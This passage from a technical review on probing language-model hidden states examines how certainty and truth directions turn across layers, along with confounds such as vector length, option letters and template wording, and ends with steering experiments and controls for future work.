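The entry-exit cosine also depends on where the segments begin and end. If a direction turns steadily by 10 degrees per layer, a segment with four steps has a cosine of 0.77 and one with eight steps has a cosine of 0.17. Longer segments tended to have lower cosines in Henry's data (a correlation of −0.53). Different settings for dividing the network would therefore change the average cosine of 0.285 even if the models stayed the same.

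The largest turn between neighbouring layers is a more robust measure, because it hardly depends on segment length. Measured as one minus the cosine, where 0 is no turn and 1 is a right angle, it averages 0.38, or about 52 degrees.

Henry calls the first layer after a segment the handoff layer and describes the direction as settled by then. Across 23 models, the handoff for certainty comes on average 89.5 per cent of the way through the network. Only threat severity settles later, at 91.1 per cent, while specificity settles earliest, at 62.9 per cent. Taken at face value, the late handoff for certainty supports the view that deep layers reorganise certain and uncertain statements.

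However, the handoff layer is based on the separation score, not on when the direction stops turning. The deepest segment always ends at the model's last layer, which makes the average later. Where there was a further layer to compare, the cosine across the segment's boundary averaged 0.828, a turn of about 34 degrees, so many directions were still turning. Henry also orders the 17 concepts by the depth of their main separation peak, and certainty ranks in the middle.

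Henry tested whether the handoff layer is special by removing the concept's direction there and measuring how much separation remained at the last layer. Removing it at the handoff layers worked better than removing it at the separation peaks in 341 of 493 combinations. But the handoff layers are usually deeper, and removing the direction later leaves the model fewer layers to restore the distinction.

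The paper's first version included a control that seemed to rule out this explanation. In the latest run of that control, the handoff layers won 361 of 382 comparisons. But the comparison was uneven, because Henry had removed directions at an average of 2.57 handoff layers and at only one control layer, which was also shallower on average. When Henry matched every handoff layer with a control layer at a similar depth, the handoff layers won only 263 of 493 comparisons (53 per cent), which is close to chance. So the advantage came mainly from depth and the number of layers, and waiting for the direction to settle had no clear benefit.

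### Why absolute cosines hide reversals

Henry's results can't show whether any direction reversed, because every cosine in the paper is an absolute value. A cosine of −0.9, nearly a complete reversal, becomes 0.9, which looks like almost no turning. Henry uses absolute values because the sign of a mean difference depends on which group the researcher calls positive.

That is true at a single layer, but the choice cancels out between layers. Exchanging the labels reverses both d(l) and d(l+1), and

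(−d(l)) · (−d(l+1)) = d(l) · d(l+1)

If the labels are the same at every layer, a negative cosine means the direction has turned by more than a right angle. Henry has published the hidden states for all 29 models, so anyone can recompute the cosines with their signs. This would directly test for the inversion that Sridhar and colleagues inferred from their plots.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers. Harmless tasks normally scored 4.52 higher than harmful ones, but when the prompt gave the model an evil persona, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. With only the absolute values of these differences, the preference would seem to have weakened rather than reversed. The reversal came from the context, since the layer and the direction were the same in both cases.

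### Affirmative and negated statements

A similar reversal between contexts disappears in deeper layers. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate truth probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested it on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they worked well on both kinds.

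To explain this, Poulis and colleagues used two directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024. The general truth direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-dependent direction also separates true from false affirmative statements, but it reverses their order when the statements are negated.

Let the first coordinate of a hidden state be the general direction and the second the polarity-dependent one. If true and false statements differ by g along the first and k along the second, the mean difference is (g, k) for affirmative statements and (g, −k) for negated ones. The cosine between them is

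(g² − k²) / (g² + k²)

In the next table, the polarity-dependent part stays the same while the general part grows. The last column gives the AUROC on negated statements for a probe trained on affirmative ones, assuming each group has a Gaussian spread with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Layers | Affirmative difference | Negated difference | Cosine between them | AUROC on negated statements |
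|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (2, 4) | (2, −4) | −0.6 | 0.03 |
| In between | (4, 4) | (4, −4) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Middle | (8, 4) | (8, −4) | 0.6 | Above 0.99 |

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives the general rule behind the last column. The gap between the groups' mean scores on a transferred probe equals the length of the new mean difference times the cosine of its angle with the probe's direction. A negative cosine therefore puts the groups in the wrong order. If the groups are far enough apart, the AUROC can be close to 0 even when the two directions are not exact opposites.

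In the example, both mean differences change by (6, 0) from the early to the middle layers. This change cancels no part of either difference and turns each direction by only 37 degrees, but the AUROC rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A rise in AUROC from near 0 to near 1 is therefore not evidence that a direction reversed between layers.

Measurements from the model fit this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, both explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. The polarity-dependent share may have fallen because later layers cancel that signal or because the general signal grows.

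Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. But the probes were trained only on affirmative statements and still separated true from false, so polarity alone can't explain the results. The early layers more likely represent whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and France match in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. A probe that detected matching pairs would be right on affirmative statements and wrong on negated ones. The middle layers would then combine the match with the word "not".

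This changes how to interpret Bürger and colleagues' finding that truth can be read from a two-dimensional subspace for both kinds of statement. They studied only layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues argue that the subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Two dimensions may still describe layer 12 well, but one of them becomes much less important a few layers later.

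Negation could mislead a certainty probe. In early layers, a probe that has learned to respond to words such as "certain" might score "It is not certain that the drug works" as certain. Testing probes on negated sentences at every layer would show whether this happens.

### When probe weights turn but averages don't

Poulis and colleagues also compared the probes' weights between layers. For simple factual statements, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, while probes from late layers were more alike, with a sharp change in the middle of the network. Statements that required counting or arithmetic showed a weaker version of this pattern.

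These comparisons describe probe weights, which can turn even if the group means stay the same. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the best weights are Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the group means. Suppose d is (1, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The best weights are then (1, 1). If the next layer adds noise that is unrelated to certainty and raises the second coordinate's variance to 9, the best weights become (1, 1/9). Their cosine with the old weights is 0.78, a turn of 39 degrees, although d has not changed.

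Conversely, the mean difference can turn while the best weights keep the same direction. If the mean difference changes from (1, 1) to (1, 9), a turn of 39 degrees, and the variances also change from (1, 1) to (1, 9), the best weights remain (1, 1).

Multiplying the weights by the covariance undoes the correction and recovers the difference between the group means. With variances of 1 and 9, for example, the weights (1, 1/9) become (1, 1). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that using the covariance of all the hidden states together gives the same direction, with only the length changed. The result, called the probe's activation pattern, is the direction in which the groups differ, which may not be the direction of the weights, the one that best separates them.

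In real models, the weights and the pattern can differ greatly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models.

| Median cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Activation pattern and probe weights | 0.30 | 0.23 |
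| Least similar pair of weights from five training runs | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar pair of mean differences from the same runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a different four fifths of the data for each of the five runs, so any two runs shared three quarters of their examples. The weights still differed noticeably between runs at the same layer. A cosine of 0.8 between the weights of neighbouring layers could therefore occur even if the direction did not turn.

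The penalty on large weights is another source of false turning. Sadeghi and Becker use the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the penalty. As λ grows, the weights approach the mean difference. What counts as a strong penalty depends on the size of the hidden states. The average variance per coordinate is about 0.01 in the Llama model that Sadeghi and Becker studied, but between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model.

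Hidden states often grow with depth, so the same penalty can have different effects at different layers. With d = (1, 1), variances of 1 and 9, and λ = 10, the weights point along (1, 0.58). If a later layer has the same arrangement but every vector is ten times longer, the weights point along (1, 0.12). The change in scale alone turns them by 23 degrees. Standardising the hidden states, or setting λ relative to the average variance as Sadeghi and Becker do, avoids the problem.

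A high AUROC at every layer doesn't show that the direction is stable, because a newly trained probe can find the direction even after it has moved. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared reasoning prompts with factual-recall prompts in Qwen3-0.6B. The mean difference and the probe weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 across 28 layers. They were furthest apart near the middle of the model, yet both separated the prompts almost perfectly there. Nabi then compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. The mean differences at matching layers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 between the two versions, but newly trained probes still reached an AUROC of 1.00.

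Testing one layer's probe on another layer's hidden states is more informative than comparing the two probes' weights, because probes can transfer well even when the cosine between their weights is low. For example, the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although the directions for definitions and empirical facts had a cosine near 0. Probes from different layers could also transfer well despite a low cosine.

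The mean difference is a better choice than a logistic probe for measuring how the direction turns from layer to layer, and it is usually almost as accurate. In 102 combinations of model and concept, Henry found an average AUROC of 0.965 for mean differences and 0.998 for logistic probes, with a median gap of 0.008. The larger gaps were concentrated in a few concepts, such as deception and threat severity. The small median gap fits the success of the two-centroid rule that Cho and colleagues used for correctness.

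### Directions that turn together

Even a real turn in the mean difference may have nothing to do with certainty in particular. If a layer rotates the whole hidden state, the direction for certainty turns, but so do the directions for truth, sentiment and everything else. The angles between them stay the same, because for any rotation R

(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b

A layer can rotate directions even though it only adds to the residual stream. For example, if a layer adds (−y/2, x/2) to every mean difference (x, y), each difference turns because the added vector is at a right angle to it.

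| | Before | Layer adds | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Certainty | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |

The certainty and truth directions both turn by 27 degrees and remain 45 degrees apart. After three such layers, each has a cosine of only 0.18 with its starting direction. Someone who tracked only the certainty direction might conclude that the model had reorganised how it represents certainty, although the angle between certainty and truth hadn't changed.

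In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found this kind of shared turning in small 12-layer models with the same design as GPT-2. Oskin fitted a rotation between layers using the hidden states of ordinary tokens, without any information about concepts. In the first part of the network, the same rotation predicted how the whole set of concept directions moved, with an R² of 0.93. Over the later layers, where the models form their next-word predictions, the best rotation captured only 0.38 of the change in the hidden states, and Oskin concludes that these layers mainly add new content.

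Shared turning could explain much of what Henry found. The directions for all 17 concepts turned substantially, each with an average entry-exit cosine below 0.5. GPT-2, whose design Oskin's models follow, had the lowest average of any model, at 0.103. But Oskin trained new models instead of studying the released GPT-2, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

Some evidence from a much larger model suggests that relationships between concepts persist across layers. Henry cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues on 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose geometry was stable across depth, especially from the early-middle to the late layers. The whole set of concepts could still rotate together from layer to layer without changing that geometry.

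Henry's published hidden states would allow a similar test for certainty. At each layer, a researcher could compute the signed cosines between the certainty direction and the other 16 concept directions. If those cosines stay nearly constant while the certainty direction turns away from its earlier orientation, the directions are turning together. If the cosines change by more than the split-half noise at the same layers, the certainty direction is moving relative to the others, as a reorganisation would require.

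## Whether separation by layer measures certainty, vector length or wording

MSU, the sensitivity measure that Sridhar and colleagues use, is an average distance, so unlike the angle between two directions, it depends on how long the hidden states are. For example, the hidden states (6, 8) and (8, 6) both have length 10, the distance between them is 2.8, and their cosine similarity is 0.96. If every number in that layer were twice as large, the distance would be 5.7 and MSU would double, but the cosine similarity and the relative arrangement of the prompts would stay the same.

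Doubling makes no difference to a probe's best attainable accuracy, because halving the weights gives the same outputs. For two Gaussian groups with the same covariance, the highest AUROC a linear probe can reach is

AUROC = Φ(D/√2), with D² = dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Here d is the mean difference, Σ is the within-group covariance, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In the earlier example, d was (3, 1) and the variances were 9 and 1, so D² = 9/9 + 1/1 = 2 and the AUROC is Φ(1) = 0.84. Doubling the hidden states makes d (6, 2) and the variances 36 and 4, so D² is still 2.

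The model itself mostly ignores length too. In most current designs, each layer rescales its input to a standard size before doing anything else:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(Norm(h(l)))

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that a layer's computation depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its length. For example, two vectors of length 10 that are 3 apart can give the next layer exactly the same pair of inputs as two vectors of length 100 that are 30 apart.

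Length still matters when the layer adds its output, because the layer adds it to the original vector, not the rescaled one. This makes long vectors harder for later layers to redirect. For example, adding (0, 10) turns (10, 0) by 45 degrees but turns (100, 0) by only about 6 degrees.

### How fast hidden states lengthen

Some of the growth in the residual stream's length comes simply from adding vectors. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so the length grows roughly as √L. Sixteen such layers would give a length of about 4, compared with 16 if all the vectors pointed the same way. Real layers fall somewhere in between, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the stream tends to lengthen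 unless layers systematically add vectors that oppose what is already there. Later layers can also write longer vectors to keep their influence on a longer stream.

*Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (Shin, 2026) has the most useful measurements for comparison with MSU, although its subject is unrelated. Shin measured the length of hidden states in order to map them into a curved space. The table gives the median length at the last token over 36 prompts.

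| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | EXAONE-3.5-7.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| One quarter | 6.17 | 40.80 | 3.17 |
| Half | 11.81 | 70.87 | 7.22 |
| Three quarters | 28.09 | 130.05 | 19.00 |
| End | 74.02 | 547.28 | 56.12 |

Vector length grows more than a hundredfold from the embedding to the end in all three models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) also describes growth of several orders of magnitude as common. But the amount of growth differs a lot between models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covers, length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

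In Llama-3.2-1B, MSU rises twelvefold from the first layer to the last. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states become twelve times longer from a quarter of the way through the model to the end. If the distance between paired prompts were a constant fraction of vector length, MSU could rise this much without the model becoming any more sensitive to certainty.

The two twelvefold rises match partly by luck, since the models and the ranges of layers differ. Common software also returns the last hidden state after a final normalisation that changes its length, so the figures for the end of the network are the least reliable. The comparison does show that a twelvefold rise is unremarkable. To interpret the rise in separation, a researcher would need the vector lengths from the same model and prompts.

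The late jump in MSU is also expected. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), the first and last layers change the length of hidden states a lot, while the middle layers change it little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, where layers in the second half change the residual stream much less relative to its size, except for the last few. In models with this pattern, a measure in raw units will tend to rise at the end regardless of what the prompts are about.

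### Distance relative to length and to spread

The simplest correction is to divide MSU by the typical length r of the hidden states at the same layer. Two vectors of length r separated by an angle θ are a distance 2r sin(θ/2) apart. Dividing by r leaves 2 sin(θ/2), which depends only on the angle. For (6, 8) and (8, 6), the result is 0.28 both before and after the vectors are doubled.

The typical length should be calculated at the final token, where MSU is measured. In Qwen2.5-7B, the longest last-token vector Shin recorded had a length of 696, but the longest at any position had a length of 15,668. The difference comes from the first two positions, which could dominate any average that included them.

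Normalising vector length can change a conclusion. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares a measure of depth with a reference value in several models. Only Gemma-3-12B was above the reference, and rescaling each token's vector to a common length moved it below.

Rescaling hidden states to length 1 probably discards little information about meaning. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on three inputs: the raw hidden state, the rescaled state, and the length alone. They used seven models, including the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that Sridhar and colleagues studied. Probes on rescaled states did almost as well as probes on raw ones, while probes on length alone stayed near chance. The length-only probe is worth repeating for certainty, which they did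 not test, because the first principal component at one layer was almost purely vector length on the prompts Lee studied.

How easily two groups can be told apart depends on the distance between their averages relative to the spread inside each group, measured along the line between the averages. Dividing the distance by vector length doesn't account for that spread. The invented layers below show how the measures can give conflicting results.

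| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical vector length | 10 | 120 |
| Distance between the averages | 3 | 30 |
| Spread within each group | 1 | 20 |
| Distance divided by length | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Distance divided by spread | 3 | 1.5 |
| AUROC, if the spread is Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The raw distance between the groups grows tenfold. Relative to vector length, the groups move slightly closer together, and a probe that scores prompts along this line gets noticeably worse at separating them. Henry's separation score measures how well this kind of probe separates the groups, which is one reason it can fall with depth while MSU rises.

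### Where correctness is easiest to read

Probe scores often peak well before the output layer. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested this on factual, logical and mathematical questions with five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Before attempting each problem, the model rated its chance of solving it. It then answered and rated the chance that its answer was right. Kale trained a logistic probe on the hidden state at the end of each rating prompt to predict whether the answer was right. Kale calls the result "confidence", but it is a correctness signal because the training labels recorded whether each answer was right.

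The probes were usually best calibrated at layers 16 to 24, and their calibration often worsened after that. Kale standardised the hidden states at every layer, so growing vector length can't explain the pattern.

Kale's detailed results cover layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 in every model, although the models differ in depth. Layer 32 is the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B but only halfway through the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, where layers 16 to 24 are in the first two fifths of the network. The deterioration "near the output" is therefore clearest in the Llama model and untested in Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen model.

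The best layer also depends on the score. The next table shows two cases, both measured after the model had answered. Lower calibration error is better.

| Layer | Llama-3.1-8B, factual: calibration error | AUROC | Qwen3-14B, logic: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

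In Llama, calibration and the ranking of right above wrong answers are both best at layer 16. In Qwen3-14B, the ranking is best at layer 32, where calibration is worst. A probe can be badly calibrated because its probabilities are too extreme, even if the hidden state separates right from wrong answers well. Worse calibration near the output therefore doesn't by itself show that the hidden state carries less information about correctness.

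Probes generally did better after the answer than before it, so timing matters as well as depth. Kale used this to train a predictor that needs less compute. It uses only the hidden state from before the answer, but is trained to match the later probe's probability instead of the right-or-wrong labels used for an ordinary probe. On logic questions, the average AUROC before the answer rose from 0.63 to 0.70, close to the later probe's 0.72. On mathematics it rose only from 0.63 to 0.65. Predictors trained on one subject gave no reliable improvement on another, consistent with the poor transfer between datasets that Cohen and colleagues found.

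A peak layer is where a linear probe can most easily read a label at one token position. The model may have computed the information elsewhere, because attention can copy it from an earlier token that had it several layers before. A decline after the peak doesn't mean the model erased the information. In the invented example, the groups differ more in the late column than in the early one, and the probe does worse only because unrelated variation has grown faster.

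The measured peak is only approximate. If a researcher samples every eighth layer, the true maximum could be several layers to either side. Testing every layer doesn't solve this, because the scores are noisy and the highest of dozens will often be at the wrong layer. Reporting the range of layers whose scores are within noise of the best one is more honest than reporting a single layer.

Kale's results concern correctness rather than worded certainty, so they don't directly contradict the late rise in MSU. Training a probe at each layer on Sridhar and colleagues' own prompts wouldn't work as a follow-up test because of the way those prompts end.

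### The answer-letter problem

Both prompts in a pair contain the same sentence and the same two verbs. In the examples that Sridhar and colleagues print, the certain copy always ends in "(A" and the uncertain one in "(B", and this letter is the only difference between them. The researchers, however, write that uncertainty markers are the only systematic difference within a pair.

The two copies differ only in the letter, which comes last, so their hidden states are identical at every earlier position. Before the first layer, the hidden state at the letter is just the letter's embedding. All certain prompts therefore share one vector and all uncertain prompts share another, so a probe would have an AUROC of exactly 1 even though no layer has yet connected the letter with a verb.

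Later layers may well connect the letter A to the verb that follows it, since attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens. The final hidden state would then contain both the letter and the certainty of the verb. But if A always goes with the certain verb, no probe, average or PCA plot can show whether it reflects the letter or the certainty.

Swapping the options in half of the prompts would separate the effect of the letter from the effect of certainty. In this invented example, the letter moves the hidden state by 5 along the first coordinate, and certainty moves it by 0.5 along the second.

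| Ending | Verb at that letter | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| (A | must | (5, 0.5) |
| (B | might | (−5, −0.5) |
| (A | might | (5, −0.5) |
| (B | must | (−5, 0.5) |

With only the top two rows, the mean difference between certain and uncertain prompts is (10, 1), almost all of it due to the letter. With all four rows, the letter cancels out and the difference is (0, 1). A probe using the direction (10, 1) would rank the top two rows correctly and the bottom two in reverse, so its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0 when the options swap.

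Swapping wouldn't fix MSU. MSU measures the distance between the two endings of each prompt before averaging, so the letter's effect doesn't cancel and the distance is about 10 in either arrangement. A usable version would compare prompts that end in the same letter, such as the first and third rows, which are 1 apart.

The paper doesn't mention swapping the option letters between the certain and uncertain verbs. Its PCA plots show certain and uncertain prompts in clearly separate clusters. If the letters had been swapped in half of the prompts and had a strong effect, the prompts would have clustered by letter, mixing certain with uncertain. So either the letters were never swapped or certainty had a stronger effect than the letter. The dataset is public, and counting how often the certain verb is option A would show which.

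### Three findings that matched templates undid

Wording can produce large effects even without answer letters. In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) reported results about conflict and doubt inside a model, then used better controls to show that grammar explained most of them.

They used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens and the tuned lens. It estimates what a hidden state would make the model say by measuring how small changes to that state affect the final one:

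J_l = average of ∂h_final/∂h_l, lens(h) = Unembed(J_l h)

If raising the first number in a middle-layer state by 0.1 raises the third number in the final state by 0.2 on average, the corresponding entry in J_l is 2. "Unembed" is the logit lens's final step. The researchers used a lens for Qwen3.5-4B that Anthropic had already fitted on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, so it was not tuned to their prompts.

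At the second-to-last token of each prompt, they added up the lens's probabilities for the words in each of three lists. The lists contained supporting words such as "true" and "correct", refuting words such as "false" and "myth", and hedging words such as "maybe" and "unclear". They didn't force the three totals to add up to 1, following neutrosophic logic, which lets a claim be partly true, partly false and partly indeterminate at once.

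The opening experiment had 20 prompts of each of three kinds. In the conflict prompts, an authoritative source asserted a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the text broke off at "Therefore, the claim that ... is". The belief prompts stated a popular myth as the user's own belief and ended "Based on my belief, the answer to whether ... is". The control prompts asked for a plain fact, such as the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Three results stood out:

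- Conflict raised the probability of refuting words to between about 200 and 50,000 times the control level in the layers the researchers list.
- False beliefs brought out hedging. In all 20 prompts, hedging words were more probable than refuting ones.
- In the conflict prompts, refuting words became much less probable towards the output, as if the model had reached a verdict and then suppressed it.

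But the three kinds of prompt also had different grammar. "The claim that ... is" makes a word like "false" a likely continuation, and "the answer to whether ... is" does the same for "depends". So the researchers wrote matched templates. When they kept the conflict wording but made the weaker source agree, refuting words were still hundreds to thousands of times more probable than in the control. Actual conflict raised their probability only about another tenfold, which was marginally significant. When they put true beliefs into the belief template, hedging was statistically indistinguishable from hedging about myths at every layer.

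When the model generated more text, the verdict no longer appeared to be suppressed. In 17 of 20 cases, the model produced an explicit verdict within twelve tokens, so the lens had been detecting a word that the model was about to output.

What survived was a balance between refuting and supporting words:

B = log₁₀(refuting) − log₁₀(supporting)

If a template makes both kinds of word a thousand times more probable, both logarithms rise by 3 and B stays the same. With the same template, B was positive for conflicting evidence and negative for agreeing evidence in all nine layers analysed. Its sign was correct for 18 of the 20 conflict prompts and 17 of the 20 agreement prompts. B was also slightly higher for false beliefs than for true ones.

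Between layers 25 and 30, the gap in the balance B between the two kinds of evidence halved, from 3.30 to 1.65. The spread shrank almost as much, so the effect size, which divides the gap by the spread, only fell from 2.48 to 2.35. The model's verdicts were therefore about as separable at layer 30 as at layer 25, although a chart of the raw gap would suggest that the signal fades near the output.

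However, B does not measure certainty. The study's closest measure of certainty was the hedging words, and their effect did not hold up. B also does not track truth in the main comparison, where every claim was true and only the weaker source's reply changed. The matched prompts still differ in whether that source denies or confirms the claim, so a rule that looked for the denying words would probably sort them at least as well as B does. The model often called true claims false when the last source denied them.

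Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues studied one model with 20 items per condition. They propose testing new items, new templates and a second model next, and comparing B with simpler measures, including a linear truth probe.

### Controls for the next experiment

Five controls would show whether a layer-by-layer result on the "must" and "might" prompts concerns certainty.

| Control | How to run it | Warning sign |
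|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | Make the certain verb option B in half of the prompts | A probe trained on one order has an AUROC near 0 on the other |
| Matched templates | Offer two verbs of similar certainty, such as "will" and "shall" | The groups separate as widely as with "must" and "might" |
| Held-out sentence families | Train on "must" and "might" with some claims, test on "should" and "could" with others | The AUROC falls to about 0.5 |
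| Shuffled labels | Swap the labels at random within pairs, then retrain and retest | The held-out AUROC stays above 0.5 |
| Text-only baseline | Train a classifier on the words and letters of the prompt | It does as well as the hidden states |

Holding out whole families matters because many pairs probably repeat a claim, so a random split would put near copies of the same sentence in both the training and test data.

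Shuffling the labels within pairs can expose mistakes such as picking the best of many layers on the same data used to report its score, but it would not expose these near copies, because their labels would then match only by chance. A variant called a control task does expose the near copies. A researcher gives each claim a random label, uses it for every prompt about that claim, and tests the probe on new prompts about the same claims. Because the labels are random, a high score shows only that the probe can recognise individual claims. The probe's score with the real labels should be much higher.

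For the printed prompts, the text-only baseline can always predict the label from the final letter alone. Once the options are swapped, word and letter counts no longer predict the label, because both groups contain the same verbs and end equally often in A and B. A classifier has to combine the final letter with the order of the options. If a linear probe succeeds on those prompts at layer 10 but fails at the embedding, some layer in between has computed which verb the letter stands for. The held-out verbs test whether the hidden state then represents certainty or just the word "must".

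## Whether the model uses the directions that probes find

Even a probe that passes all five controls shows only that a hidden state contains information about certainty. Later layers may not use that information. Suppose a layer writes the same number s into two coordinates, giving the hidden state (s, s), and every later layer reads only the first. A probe on the second coordinate predicts s perfectly, but changing that coordinate doesn't affect the output.

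In a real model, a probe can easily read certainty from a direction that the model doesn't use for that purpose. A layer may compute something else that happens to correlate with certainty. It may also write information that only the next layer needs, which then stays in the residual stream.

Testing whether the model uses a direction means changing its hidden states. In the table, ŵ is a direction of length 1, α is the strength of the push, and h* is the hidden state of another example. The k columns of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other.

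| Intervention | New hidden state | What a clear effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αŵ | The direction can change the output |
| Erasure | h − (ŵ·h)ŵ | Whatever reads the hidden state next needs the direction |
| Distributed alignment search | h + RRᵀ(h* − h) | k dimensions are enough to carry the effect |

If h = (5, 2) and ŵ = (1, 0), steering with α = 3 gives (8, 2), erasure gives (0, 2), and swapping in the first coordinate of h* = (1, 7) gives (1, 2). Distributed alignment search learns which k directions to swap.

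The conclusion also depends on what the researcher measures after the intervention. Cho and colleagues used all three interventions on the correctness signal, but they measured the model's own answers only in the steering experiment.

### Steering and the error rate

Cho and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen2-7B on 200 TruthfulQA questions. They then added the probe's direction to every token's hidden state at layer 20 of 28 while the model answered the other 617 questions. The largest addition was a quarter of the average hidden state's length. The model got 56 per cent of the questions wrong without steering, 61 per cent with the largest addition towards "incorrect", and 52 per cent with the largest addition towards "correct".

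The table shows the change between those two extremes for six models, in percentage points. A positive number means the error rate fell as α rose.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Direction at a right angle to the learned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
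| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The evidence that the models use the learned direction is good for the Qwen models and poor for Gemma, where both controls moved the error rate more than the learned direction did. Cho and colleagues subtract the right-angle control's effect from the learned direction's effect, which gives Gemma a "specificity" of 7.3 points. But the control is a random direction, so its sign is arbitrary. Reversing it would change its effect from −4.5 to 4.5 points and the specificity to −1.7.

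The scoring is another weakness. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the reference list of right answers than with the list of wrong ones. When Cho and colleagues compared this method with a language model's judgements on 300 free-form answers, the two often disagreed, so they didn't report a detection score for such answers. The steering result depends on the same word matching, so steering could change an answer's score by changing its wording, without making the answer truer.

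The probe's direction may also be a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions between a probe's weights and the mean difference in three models, adjusting the strength so that each disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best probe for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but pushing along its weights shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as pushing along the mean difference did. Counting only the part of the push that lies along the mean difference predicted which directions would steer best. In the earlier example, the probe's weights and the mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.6, so only 60 per cent of a push along the weights would count.

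Steering also works better on some answers than on others. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts, using the mean difference between questions the models answered correctly at least once in six attempts and questions they never did. They called a wrong answer confident if at least four of five further samples repeated it, and uncertain if at most two did. The table shows how much more often the models abstained, in percentage points.

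| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The push therefore did little to reduce confident mistakes, the kind that matter most on TruthfulQA. The models already abstained on most of these questions, so the direction mostly separates questions they would decline from questions they would answer correctly.

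The same pattern appears within a single response. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, steered Llama-3.2-3B towards a chosen answer at different points in its reasoning. In a problem about the sale of a book, steering often worked before the model wrote the word "loss" and almost never worked afterwards. Across that response, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the probability the model already assigned to the chosen answer. The study covered only a few problems, but it suggests that steering may fail because the answer is already settled, rather than because the model doesn't use the direction.

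Steering can also fail because the direction was poorly chosen. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined grammatical information that probes could read but that the models' answers did not reflect. Adding a probe's direction to the hidden state did not change the output at any strength, but replacing the whole hidden state with one from another sentence did. In the (s, s) example, steering the second coordinate also fails, while replacing both coordinates succeeds.

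### What erasure can and can't show

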